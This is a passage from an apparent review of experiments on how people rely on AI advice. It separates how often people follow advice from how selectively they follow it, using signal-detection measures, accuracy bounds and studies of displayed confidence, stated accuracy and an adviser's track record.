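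The false alarms also harmed performance in ways that the following rate does not capture. When an alarm was true, students with the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, against 0.37 seconds with the aid that only missed failures, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target less well than students with the perfect aid while the alarm was silent, even though the silence was always correct. This conflicts with Meyer's rational pattern, in which false alarms should not affect how people respond to silence. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared similar pairs of 60%-accurate aids while tracking pilots' eyes in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Dixon and colleagues say that frequent false alarms in that experiment drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

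Each group in the gauge experiment had only eight students, and the aids were extreme, since each made only one kind of mistake. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, used aids that made both kinds. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, which stood for a threat. A red "threat" or green "no threat" cue appeared before each image, and the students learned after each answer whether they had been right. Four groups received different cues:

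| Red cues right | Green cues right | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 1.93 |
| 75% | 90% | 1.93 |
| 90% | 95% | 3.03 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.03 |

Within each pair with equal sensitivity, the researchers detected no difference in how well students distinguished threats from harmless images. An aid's balance of errors may therefore matter less when it makes both kinds of mistake and people see a cue every time. However, with groups of 15, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

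Wiczorek and colleagues also compared groups whose green cues were right equally often, 90% of the time. Students did not rely on the green cues at all when the red cues were right 75% of the time, but did when the red cues were right 95% of the time. The second group's aid was also more capable, with a sensitivity of 3.03 rather than 1.93, so the result doesn't establish that distrust of the red cues spread to the green ones, although it looks that way. Adjusting the threshold could not have kept sensitivity equal, because with the share of threats fixed, an aid's sensitivity and the reliability of its green cues together determine the reliability of its red cues.

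### Accuracy and sensitivity both held fixed

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, managed to hold both average accuracy and sensitivity fixed while changing the threshold. Seventy adults from a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained one. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant did 100 images with a low rate of false alarms and 100 with a high rate:

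| | Low false-alarm rate | High false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms, out of 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Aid is right | 83% | 83% |
| Alarms that are true | 87% | 79% |

The researchers set the aid's d′ at about 2 in both conditions. They told half of the participants whether its false-alarm rate was high or low. Participants who were not told reported mines more readily when the aid had more false alarms, while those who were told answered in much the same way with both versions of the aid.

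Knocton and colleagues suggest that uninformed participants relied on the aid too heavily. That may be true, but the result doesn't show that participants followed the aid more strongly when it had more false alarms. The aid marked a mine in 57 of 100 images at the high false-alarm rate and 45 at the low rate, so someone who followed both versions equally strongly would also have reported more mines at the high rate.

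The two aids' equal accuracy also depended on half of the images containing a mine. In a more realistic search, with mines in a tenth of the images, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have made the aid with the low false-alarm rate right 87% of the time and the one with the high rate right 77%.

Both groups had the same aid, so comparing them comes closer to testing only how strongly people follow it. Informed participants reported more trust in the aid but were no better at telling mines from other objects. The instructions may have reduced any benefit of being informed, because they gave false-alarm rates of 24% and 12% "of the trials" when those were shares of the images without mines. As shares of all images, the rates were 12% and 6%.

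### The same answer on every case

Two AIs with the same hits and false alarms may still be wrong on different cases. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the person was right on 70 and the AI on 80, and they were both wrong on 10. A second AI could also be right on 80 cases but make all 20 of its errors on cases that the person gets wrong too. The person would disagree with the first AI on 30 cases and with the second on only 10.

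If the person switches to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements, team accuracy is 74% with either AI, but the following rate is 82% with the first and 94% with the second. Someone who always knew which answer to choose would get 90 cases right with the first AI and only 80 with the second. Matching the AIs' error rates is therefore not enough for experiments on selectivity.

The surest way to keep capability the same is to record the AI's answers once and show every group the same ones on the same cases. Differences between the groups then can't come from the accuracy of the answers. This works well for alarms and multiple-choice questions, but not for open conversation, where an AI's answers depend on what each person asks. Experimenters who allow conversation can instead match the AI's accuracy or patterns of error across groups.

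Kunar's experiments show that people's performance and their use of advice can vary even when the cues are equally accurate. People with no medical training searched 1,000 breast X-rays, 100 of which contained a mass. Red boxes marked suspicious areas, but only 60 of the 305 boxes (about 20%) marked a real mass. People missed fewer masses when they searched each image before seeing the boxes than when the boxes appeared with the image, and they made no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the boxes, they did so on only 34% of images, so they received less advice even though the advice available was just as accurate.

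Timing can matter as well. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed 46 young drivers dashcam videos and asked them to indicate which side a hazard was on. The same three beeps warned of real hazards at different moments. Drivers located the hazard an average of 77 milliseconds after it began when the beeps came half a second before it, and 289 milliseconds after it began when the beeps and the hazard started together. A laboratory computer can play the beeps early as easily as late, but a real car would have to predict the hazard, so the earlier warning would require a more capable system even though it sounds the same.

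### Whether explanations and confidence scores belong to capability

Extra information can make the same answers more useful. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. If the person sees only the AI's answers and can't tell which are wrong, the best strategy is to follow them all and be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the AI adds a confidence score, which is 95% on half of the cases and 65% on the other half. The scores are *calibrated*, meaning that answers scored 95% are right 95% of the time, and likewise for 65%. If the person is equally accurate on both halves, they can follow the confident answers, use their own judgement for the rest, and be right (95% + 70%) / 2 = 82.5% of the time.

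On a narrow definition, capability is the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the scores are part of how it presents them. The extra 2.5 points then come from better selectivity. This definition makes experiments simple, because researchers can show the same answers with and without scores or explanations, and anyone can check that capability stayed the same. The drawback is that an AI with calibrated scores counts as no more capable than one that gives the same answers with random scores, although a doctor would have good reason to prefer the calibrated one.

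On a broad definition, capability includes everything the AI conveys about the right decision. Signal detection theory gives some support to this definition. An aid produces an alarm by reducing a score to a yes or no, which discards information. Two aids that compute the same scores but use different thresholds give different alarms. If they displayed the scores instead, they would be equally useful, and users could set their own thresholds. On this definition, adding calibrated scores raises capability, so an experiment that adds them can't isolate the effect of stronger following.

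Confident wording that is the same for every case differs from a calibrated score. *The message matters* (2024) compared cancer-detection messages that used the word "Present" with others that used "Likely", but each experiment used only one of the two, so the wording couldn't help people tell more certain cases from less certain ones. The researchers detected no overall difference in how many cancers people missed. This doesn't show that wording never matters. Changing the wording in this way would leave capability unchanged on either definition, as long as the recommendations stayed the same.

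Explanations are harder to classify because they can contain evidence, persuasion or both. A doctor may notice something new if an AI points out that a shadow on an X-ray has an irregular edge, but learns nothing about the patient if the AI says it has examined the image carefully. An explanation can also reveal the AI's mistake, such as by describing an edge that isn't there. Experimenters could separate these effects by showing some participants the facts from the explanation without the AI's answer. If those participants made better decisions than people who saw neither, the explanation contained useful evidence and would count towards capability on the broad definition.

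Holding the total information fixed is stricter still, because it also covers what people learn about the AI. In Knocton and colleagues' study, the informed participants saw no extra evidence about any image, but knowing the false-alarm rate could help them decide how seriously to take an alarm. Describing an AI as highly accurate changes its perceived capability and, if the description is true, also gives people a better reason to follow it. Even an assertive tone is informative if people have learned that assertive advice is usually right. Under this standard, an experimenter can still change how much people earn for correct answers, how long they have, or whether they may override the AI, but very little about the advice itself.

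The narrow definition is more practical for most experiments if researchers publish the AI's answer on every case and state what else each group saw. They can then attribute a difference between groups to how people used those answers. To claim that stronger following was the cause, they would also have to show that the treatment did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

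## Following more often and following more selectively

Even if every participant sees the same AI answers, a treatment can change decisions in two ways. People may follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong, or they may get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Only the first is purely a change in how strongly people follow the AI.

In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the person switched to the AI's answer in 40% of the 30 disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose one treatment raises both rates to 60%, while another keeps the number of switches at 12 but shifts them towards cases where the AI is right:

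| | Before | Follows more | Follows more selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (20 cases) | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Switches in all disagreements | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Team accuracy | 74% | 76% | 78% |

The second treatment raises accuracy twice as much as the first, although the person adopts the AI's answer no more often than before. The difference matters more with a worse AI. If the AI were right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, the same changes in switching rates would lower accuracy by 2 points under the first treatment and raise it by 5 under the second.

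In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) model how confidence scores can improve selectivity. Their ideal user follows the AI only when its score suggests that it is more likely to be right than they are. For a user who is right 70% of the time, their formula gives a team accuracy of 86% with an AI that is right 75% of the time and scores a right answer above a wrong one in 92% of comparisons. With an AI that is right 80% of the time but scores a right answer above a wrong one in only 64% of comparisons, the same user's team accuracy is 81%. In their experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots and picked the most common colour. Participants made better decisions when the AI's scores separated its right and wrong answers more clearly.

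### How the following rate limits accuracy

A following rate on its own says little about accuracy, but it does set limits. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *r* the following rate, both as shares of all cases. In a task with two possible answers, the final decision is right if the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. If *x* is the share of cases in which the AI is right and the person follows it, then the person:

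- overrides right advice in a − x of cases
- follows wrong advice in r − x
- overrides wrong advice in the remaining 1 − a − r + x

Adding the two kinds of right decision gives:

team accuracy = x + (1 − a − r + x) = 1 − a − r + 2x

The most *x* can be is the smaller of *a* and *r*, which makes team accuracy 1 − |a − r|. The least it can be is zero or a + r − 1, whichever is larger, which makes team accuracy |a + r − 1|. So:

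|a + r − 1| ≤ team accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − r|

Suppose an AI is right on 20 of 30 cases, so *a* is 2/3, and a person also follows it on 20 cases. The person could follow all the right advice, override all the wrong advice, and get every case right. At worst, they follow all 10 wrong answers, override 10 right ones, and get 10 cases right. Their accuracy can therefore range from 33.3% to 100%.

If the person follows the AI on 27 of the 30 cases and overrides it on three, *r* is 0.9. If all three overrides correct an error, the person gets 23 cases right, or 76.7%. If all three reject right advice, the person gets 17 right, or 56.7%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives limits of 43.3% and 77.7% for the same values. Three overrides cannot produce those limits, but the mistake does not affect the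 paper's experiment.

That experiment was a pilot in which 121 online participants decided whether to grant 12 loans, with an AI that was right about eight of them. Some saw only its recommendation, while others also saw the financial return it predicted for each choice. Those who saw the predictions followed right advice more often (84% of the time versus 80%), but also wrong advice (71% versus 62%). Overall, they followed the AI about 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Team accuracy was about 66% in both groups because the gain on right advice and the loss on wrong advice cancelled out. The pilot was too small to establish any of these effects, and the rise in following wrong advice could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

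### The quantity and quality of reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues plot these limits on a chart, with the following rate on the horizontal axis and team accuracy on the vertical. They use *quantity* of reliance to mean the following rate, and *quality* of reliance to mean how well people choose when to follow the AI. A treatment moves a group from one point on the chart to another.

In their example, the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it half the time without being able to tell when it is right, so team accuracy is 50%. One treatment cuts following to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both raise team accuracy to 60%. Under the first, people follow only right advice but reject much of it. Under the second, they follow nearly all advice, and every override is a mistake. A researcher who measured only accuracy would think the two treatments equally good.

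The chart also includes a line for people who can't tell right advice from wrong. They follow the same share of both, so their expected accuracy is:

team accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·(1 − a)

Each extra percentage point of following adds 2a − 1 points of accuracy, which is 0.4 points for an AI that is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7). When a treatment raises both following and accuracy, researchers can compare the accuracy gain with what this rate predicts. If the gain is no larger, more frequent following is enough to explain it, without people having become more selective.

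Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often than it is right, and under-reliance as following it less often. People can reach perfect accuracy only if they follow the AI exactly as often as it is right. But matching these rates is a poor target for people who can't spot the AI's errors. If they follow a 70%-accurate AI 70% of the time, they will be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they always follow it.

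People who override a good AI too often cannot beat it, however well they choose which cases to override. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person has to follow it on more than 80% of cases to do better than the AI alone. When there are few cases, people can also beat the AI by luck. If an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows it on seven chosen at random, the person has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. A researcher who selected the participants who beat the AI would therefore include some who had no selectivity at all.

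Schoeffer and colleagues measure quality by where a team's accuracy falls within the attainable range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. This score has a drawback in experiments that change how often people follow advice. If people can't tell right advice from wrong, their score is 1 − *r* whenever *r*, the share of advice they follow, is between 1 − *a* and *a*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. If they go from following a 70%-accurate AI 40% of the time to 60%, their score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, although they are no worse at spotting errors. It's safer to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

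### Splitting the loss

People may gain little from choosing well between their own answer and the AI's if the available information doesn't show when the AI is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information (the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer) and knows how likely each answer is to be right on cases of that kind.

Suppose that, in the 100-case example, 20 of the 30 disagreements concern clear photographs and 10 concern blurred ones. The AI is right in 18 of the clear cases and 2 of the blurred ones, and the person is right in the rest. They both get another 60 cases right. The method then has four steps:

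1. The *rational baseline* is the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer. Here it is 80%, the AI's accuracy.
2. The *rational benchmark* is what the ideal decision-maker would score. They would follow the AI on clear photographs and the person on blurred ones, and get 60 + 18 + 8 = 86 cases right. They would side with the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so Guo and colleagues would call 67% the appropriate reliance level.
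3. The next figure is the best score attainable at the reliance level people actually show. The person in the example switched in 12 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker limited to 12 switches would make all of them on clear photographs and get an expected 79.6 cases right.
4. The last figure is the score that people actually achieve, which is 74%.

*Reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the best score at the actual reliance level, here 6.4 points. *Discrimination loss* is the remaining 5.6 points of the shortfall, which come from switching on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 6 points, so that researchers can compare experiments with different potential gains.

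This split shows where accuracy is lost, but discrimination loss doesn't measure people's ability to discriminate. If the person in the example switched in 67% of disagreements, still without regard to who was right, team accuracy would rise to 76.7%. Reliance loss would fall to zero, but discrimination loss would rise from 5.6 to 9.3 points. It would rise because choosing the right cases matters more at that reliance level, even though the person would be no worse at telling right advice from wrong. A researcher who compared discrimination losses before and after a treatment could mistake a pure rise in compliance strength for a fall in selectivity.

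The method needs more data than most experiments collect. For every decision, researchers need the correct answer, the AI's answer, the person's answer without the AI, the final decision, and the information the person could see. They also need to say how much each right or wrong decision is worth.

Estimating the benchmark is harder when every case is unique, as with written reviews. If an analyst treats each case as its own category, the ideal decision-maker gets every case right, because the analyst already knows the answer to each one. Guo and colleagues use the resulting score as an upper limit on the benchmark. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, work out the best choice for each group, and test those choices on data they set aside.

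Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a US law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed it more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but find that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall from the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would have barely helped.

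In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker who had the AI's answers would gain little from theirs. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of the words that influenced the AI, but less discrimination loss.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had less reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but slightly more discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer can therefore change both quantities the researcher hopes to measure with it.

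Guo and colleagues' method assumes that people choose between two answers, so it doesn't cover estimates that fall between them. Researchers also can't use it to determine whether people misjudge the AI's chances of being right or their own.

### Advice-taking as signal detection

Signal detection theory offers a measure of selectivity, sensitivity (d′), that does not depend on the reliance level in the same way. The person is the detector, following right advice is a hit, following wrong advice is a false alarm, and the threshold is a general reluctance to follow. If only compliance strength changes, the threshold moves and d′ stays the same.

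*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.43 and a strong reluctance to switch.

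Whether people would gain more by following the AI more often or more selectively depends on the task. In a dataset of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have improved a lot just by following it more often. In a dataset on whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their threshold for following the AI was already close to neutral, and they could have improved a lot only by becoming much better at telling its good advice from its bad.

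Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement between the first person and the AI. On average, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48, only slightly above 0.43. Berger and colleagues identify both poor discrimination and too little use of advice as problems, but these averages suggest that the procedure did better mainly because the AI's answer was chosen more often.

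Researchers also use signal detection theory to study people's answers, which is easy to confuse with using it to study whether they accept advice. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People with the AI needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people without it, but the researchers detected no difference in sensitivity or overall accuracy. This threshold is for saying "present", not for accepting advice. Someone who followed the AI more closely would not change it if the AI said "present" as often as they would have on their own.

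### The used-car experiment

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing more of an AI's reasoning changes how often people follow it, how selectively they follow it, or both. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not professional dealers. Each participant saw 16 online listings, with photographs and specifications, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had independently set the correct answers.

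The researchers generated all the advice in advance with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They asked the model to judge each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. Every participant saw the third judgement as the overall advice. In a two-by-two design, the researchers randomly varied whether people also saw the other two judgements and whether the advice came with a written explanation. This gave four groups of 60.

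The separate assessments agreed on half of the listings and disagreed on the other half. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time in both halves. Agreement therefore did not predict whether the advice was right, so better advice could not explain any response to agreement.

| What people saw | Followed the AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Team accuracy |
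|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 64.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 70.0% | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 68.9% | 71.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 74.1% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Following rose by 9.2 points and team accuracy by 5.1 points from the plainest display to the richest. When the AI is right 75% of the time, each extra point of following adds half a point of accuracy if following rises equally for right and wrong advice. A 9.2-point rise of this kind would therefore add about 4.6 points of accuracy, nearly all of the observed gain.

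The prediction depends on what "indiscriminate" means. In the simple model with compliance strength *c*, raising *c* removes the same proportion of right and wrong overrides. People with the plainest display overrode the AI on 35.1% of listings, and were wrong more than twice as often as right when they did. If they had dropped 9.2 percentage points of those overrides at random, their accuracy would have risen by about 3.5 points. Better selectivity might explain the remaining 1.6 points of the accuracy difference between the two groups, but that difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the remainder equally well.

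The statistical tests give mixed support for the individual treatments. Across both versions of the display, explanations raised team accuracy by 2.9 points, which was significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025) but would have been borderline on a two-sided test. Separate assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.074). The researchers found no significant evidence that explanations made the separate assessments more useful (p = 0.30). The 5.1-point gain from the plainest display to the richest was significant.

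The effects on following were clearer. Separate assessments made people follow right advice significantly more often (74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%) but override wrong advice significantly less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). Explanations raised following of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while overrides of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues tested directly whether either treatment affected following differently for right and wrong advice and found no significant difference, so these results don't show that explanations improved selectivity more than separate assessments did.

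This doesn't establish that selectivity stayed the same, because the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. With 60 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point effect on accuracy for either treatment overall, or a 5.9-point difference between two individual groups. The estimated effects of both treatments were below 3.7 points. Selectivity is even harder to measure, because each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice.

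The experiment also used the one-step format, so its figures are following rates, not compliance strength. Because people were randomly assigned, about the same share of each group should have agreed with the AI even without its advice, so the rise is good evidence of greater influence. But the data can't show how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer under each display, and they can't be used to calculate Guo and colleagues' two losses separately. The explanations may also have contained useful evidence about the cars, which would count as extra capability under the broad definition.

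Mishra and colleagues had expected showing separate assessments to help most when the two disagreed, because people would then check the advice more carefully. Instead, the display made a difference when the assessments agreed. People then followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Both rates stayed almost the same when the assessments disagreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and the researchers had made agreement uninformative.

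In a real system, disagreement between assessments might predict errors, and people who received feedback might learn to treat disagreement as a warning. The same display could then lead people to follow the AI more selectively as well as more often. Participants in this experiment never learned whether their decisions were right, so they could not find out how well agreement predicted correct advice.

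## Same answers, different presentation or reputation

To change only how strongly people follow an AI, experimenters usually give every group the same AI answers and vary what people see or learn about the AI. They can change the name on the advice, its tone, its displayed confidence, or the AI's stated accuracy or its record on earlier cases.

### Freezing the advice

A typical experiment has seven steps:

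1. Choose the cases and establish the right answers.
2. Run the AI on every case once and save its answers and any explanations.
3. Score the saved answers, which gives the AI's capability on exactly the cases that people will see.
4. Randomly assign people to groups, and give every group the same cases and the same AI answers.
5. Record each person's own answer.
6. Show the advice, with one feature changed between groups, and record the final decision.
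7. Compare how often each group switches to the AI's answer, separately for right and wrong advice.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters. If people hear that the AI is excellent before they give their own answer, they may put less effort into it. The groups would then disagree with the AI on different cases, so their switching rates would not be comparable even though the advice is the same. Showing the label or accuracy claim only after the first answer avoids this on the first case. On later cases people have already seen the label or claim, so the researcher should check that the groups' first answers are equally accurate.

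*More Isn't Always Better* changed the tone of the advice without any risk of changing the answers. Simple statistical models made the predictions, with each model getting exactly 35 of 50 cases right, and OpenAI's GPT-4o only wrote the explanations. In one of the two studies, the researchers told GPT-4o to write in a more human-like tone. Participants found the human-like advisers more useful in some tasks but felt no more pressure to conform to them. The comparison group came from the other study, so differences between the two sets of participants could have hidden or exaggerated an effect.

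### Displayed confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the recommended answers the same and exaggerated how confident the AI seemed. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level from census details. Each task had 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice as a marker on the same slider, and could then revise. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its original confidence was roughly calibrated.

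If the adviser's confidence in its answer is *p*, the displayed confidence was:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)), where A = ln(p / (1 − p))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original confidence. Raising β to 1 makes it show 60% as 80% and 90% as 96%. The recommended answer never changes. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose α and β to make people's final answers as good as possible, using a model of how earlier participants had responded to advice.

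They then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. With the exaggerated version, people revised their responses 3.3 percentage points more often on average, and their accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

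The simple formula for team accuracy predicts this when the adviser is better than the person. The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, while people in the earlier data were right 64% and 71% of the time before seeing advice. The gains were smaller for sarcasm and income, where the advice was right 78% of the time and people were right 73% and 70%.

The experiment doesn't show how much compliance strength rose, because it counted any noticeable move of the slider as a "revision", even one towards greater confidence in the same answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues also accept that the display can mislead users, and say their method is not ready for practical use.

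### Stated accuracy

Researchers can also tell people how accurate the AI is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments on how people respond to a model's stated accuracy and to the accuracy they observe. The experiments measured people's reported trust and how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could depend on what people observed. Experimenters who vary stated accuracy therefore also have to control what people see of the AI's performance.

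That experiment predates today's language models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, an old model by late 2026, to help people detect lies. Participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one told the truth. They guessed which contestant was truthful, saw GPT-4's guess, and could switch to it.

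The researchers collected GPT-4's guesses on 132 transcripts in advance, and 74 (56%) were right. By choosing which transcripts to use, they created three advisers that were right on one, two or three of five transcripts (20%, 40% or 60%). They told only some participants how accurate their adviser was.

Participants with the 20% adviser did worse after seeing its guesses than on their own, unless they knew how poor it was. With the 60% adviser, people improved by about the same amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how good they expected the AI to be, and concluded that people relied too much on the poor advisers because they expected them to be better, while the 60% adviser roughly matched expectations.

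For each adviser, people who knew its accuracy and people who did not saw the same transcripts and guesses, so comparing the two groups holds the advice fixed. Comparing different advisers changes the transcripts as well as the advice, because each adviser had its own five. People working alone did worse than chance on the 20% adviser's transcripts but better than chance on the others, so the least accurate adviser also had the hardest cases.

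Even a true accuracy figure tells people something about the correct answer, as well as encouraging or discouraging them from following the adviser. Random guessing among three contestants is right 33% of the time, so someone who knows that an adviser is right only 20% of the time can infer that its choice is probably wrong.

### An adviser with a track record

Outside experiments, people often judge an adviser by its past advice rather than by a stated percentage. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) created track records for advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

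In most of the conversations the adviser was a language model, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so no group's adviser was more agreeable than another's. In the fifth conversation, the test, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it changed the participant's answer in this final conversation:

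| Experiment | Correct answer revealed after each conversation | Average confidence in first answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

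In Experiment 3, 203 students had these conversations. Among those who learned the correct answer after each one, a good record made the adviser far more persuasive. It succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the adviser with a bad record. Among those who did not learn the answers, the adviser with the bad record succeeded slightly more often (48% against 38%), but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). People apparently needed feedback to learn whether the adviser was reliable.

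The final conversation in Experiment 3 was always about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, and following it more meant making more mistakes. Among participants who received feedback, 33% of those whose adviser had a good record ended with the right answer, compared with 79% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. This measures how strongly people follow wrong advice, but not whether a good record makes them more selective about which advice they follow. In the other three experiments, the adviser's final position was right about half the time.

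A good record may not raise trust much above where it starts. In Experiment 4, the AI changed people's answers in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them. After four conversations in which it had been right, the rate was 90%, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI adviser starts high and falls when people see it make mistakes. An exploratory comparison that better matched how often the AI was right suggests that trust did rise, from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), but the result weakened when the researchers used a different baseline.

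### Why the final conversation matters

During the first four conversations, an adviser with a good record is also giving better advice. People may follow it more because they trust its record or because they find right answers easier to accept. The final conversation separates these explanations because the adviser's task is the same in every group and only its record differs.

Participants in Experiment 2 received no feedback. In the first four conversations, the always-right adviser won 83% of disagreements and the always-wrong adviser won 53%. In the final conversation, they succeeded 90% and 89% of the time. This suggests that participants had not learned which adviser to trust. The earlier gap probably arose because right answers were easier to argue for than wrong ones, at least on questions where participants already felt confident.

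The groups are well matched, but not exactly. Within each experiment, the researchers used the same rule to choose everyone's final question, but which question a person got depended on their earlier answers and confidence. Random assignment balances these differences on average.

The model wrote its arguments live, so the advice could differ between participants. It also had access to all its earlier conversations with the participant, so its final argument may have depended on its record. Across the experiments, AI advisers gave up their assigned position in 0.8% of first conversations but 9.0% of fifth ones. When they disagreed with the participant, they succeeded 71% of the time if they held their position and 8% if they gave it up. If people who distrusted the adviser argued back harder and made it give up its position more often, some of the gap between 67% and 21% would come from worse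 advice rather than reputation.

Another part of Experiment 3 removes this problem by replacing the conversation, for some participants, with a single line presenting one answer as correct, with no argument. With feedback, these participants switched to the wrong answer 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. Track record therefore affects how often people follow advice even when the wording is fixed.

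A good record raised switching by 19 percentage points for hints and 46 for conversations. But hints persuaded fewer people to begin with, and the effects are closer when measured as odds, with a good record multiplying the odds of switching by about 5 for hints and 8 for conversations. The planned statistical test showed no significant difference between the two effects (p = 0.57).

Comparisons between experiments are much less reliable. An always-wrong adviser succeeded 89% of the time without feedback in Experiment 2 and 48% in Experiment 3. But participants had little confidence in their answer to the final question in Experiment 2 and were almost certain of it in Experiment 3, so the lower rate doesn't show that the second group was more suspicious. Experiments 1 and 2 also took place at different times, so differences between their participants could have contributed to the apparent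 effect of feedback. Experiment 3 is better evidence for that effect because it assigned feedback at random. Experiment 4 used a newer model, GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, and recruited online workers rather than students.

Experiment 4 also included human advisers, who received the same instructions as the AI. A perfect record raised success from 55% to 90% for the AI, but only from 45% to 51% for the human advisers. Human advisers often argued badly even when their answers were right, making false statements in 35% of those conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. People may give an adviser less credit for being right if its reasons are poor. If so, the effect of a good record depends on the quality of the present advice, and an experiment with only one adviser can't show how large the effect would be for another.

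### Perceived capability

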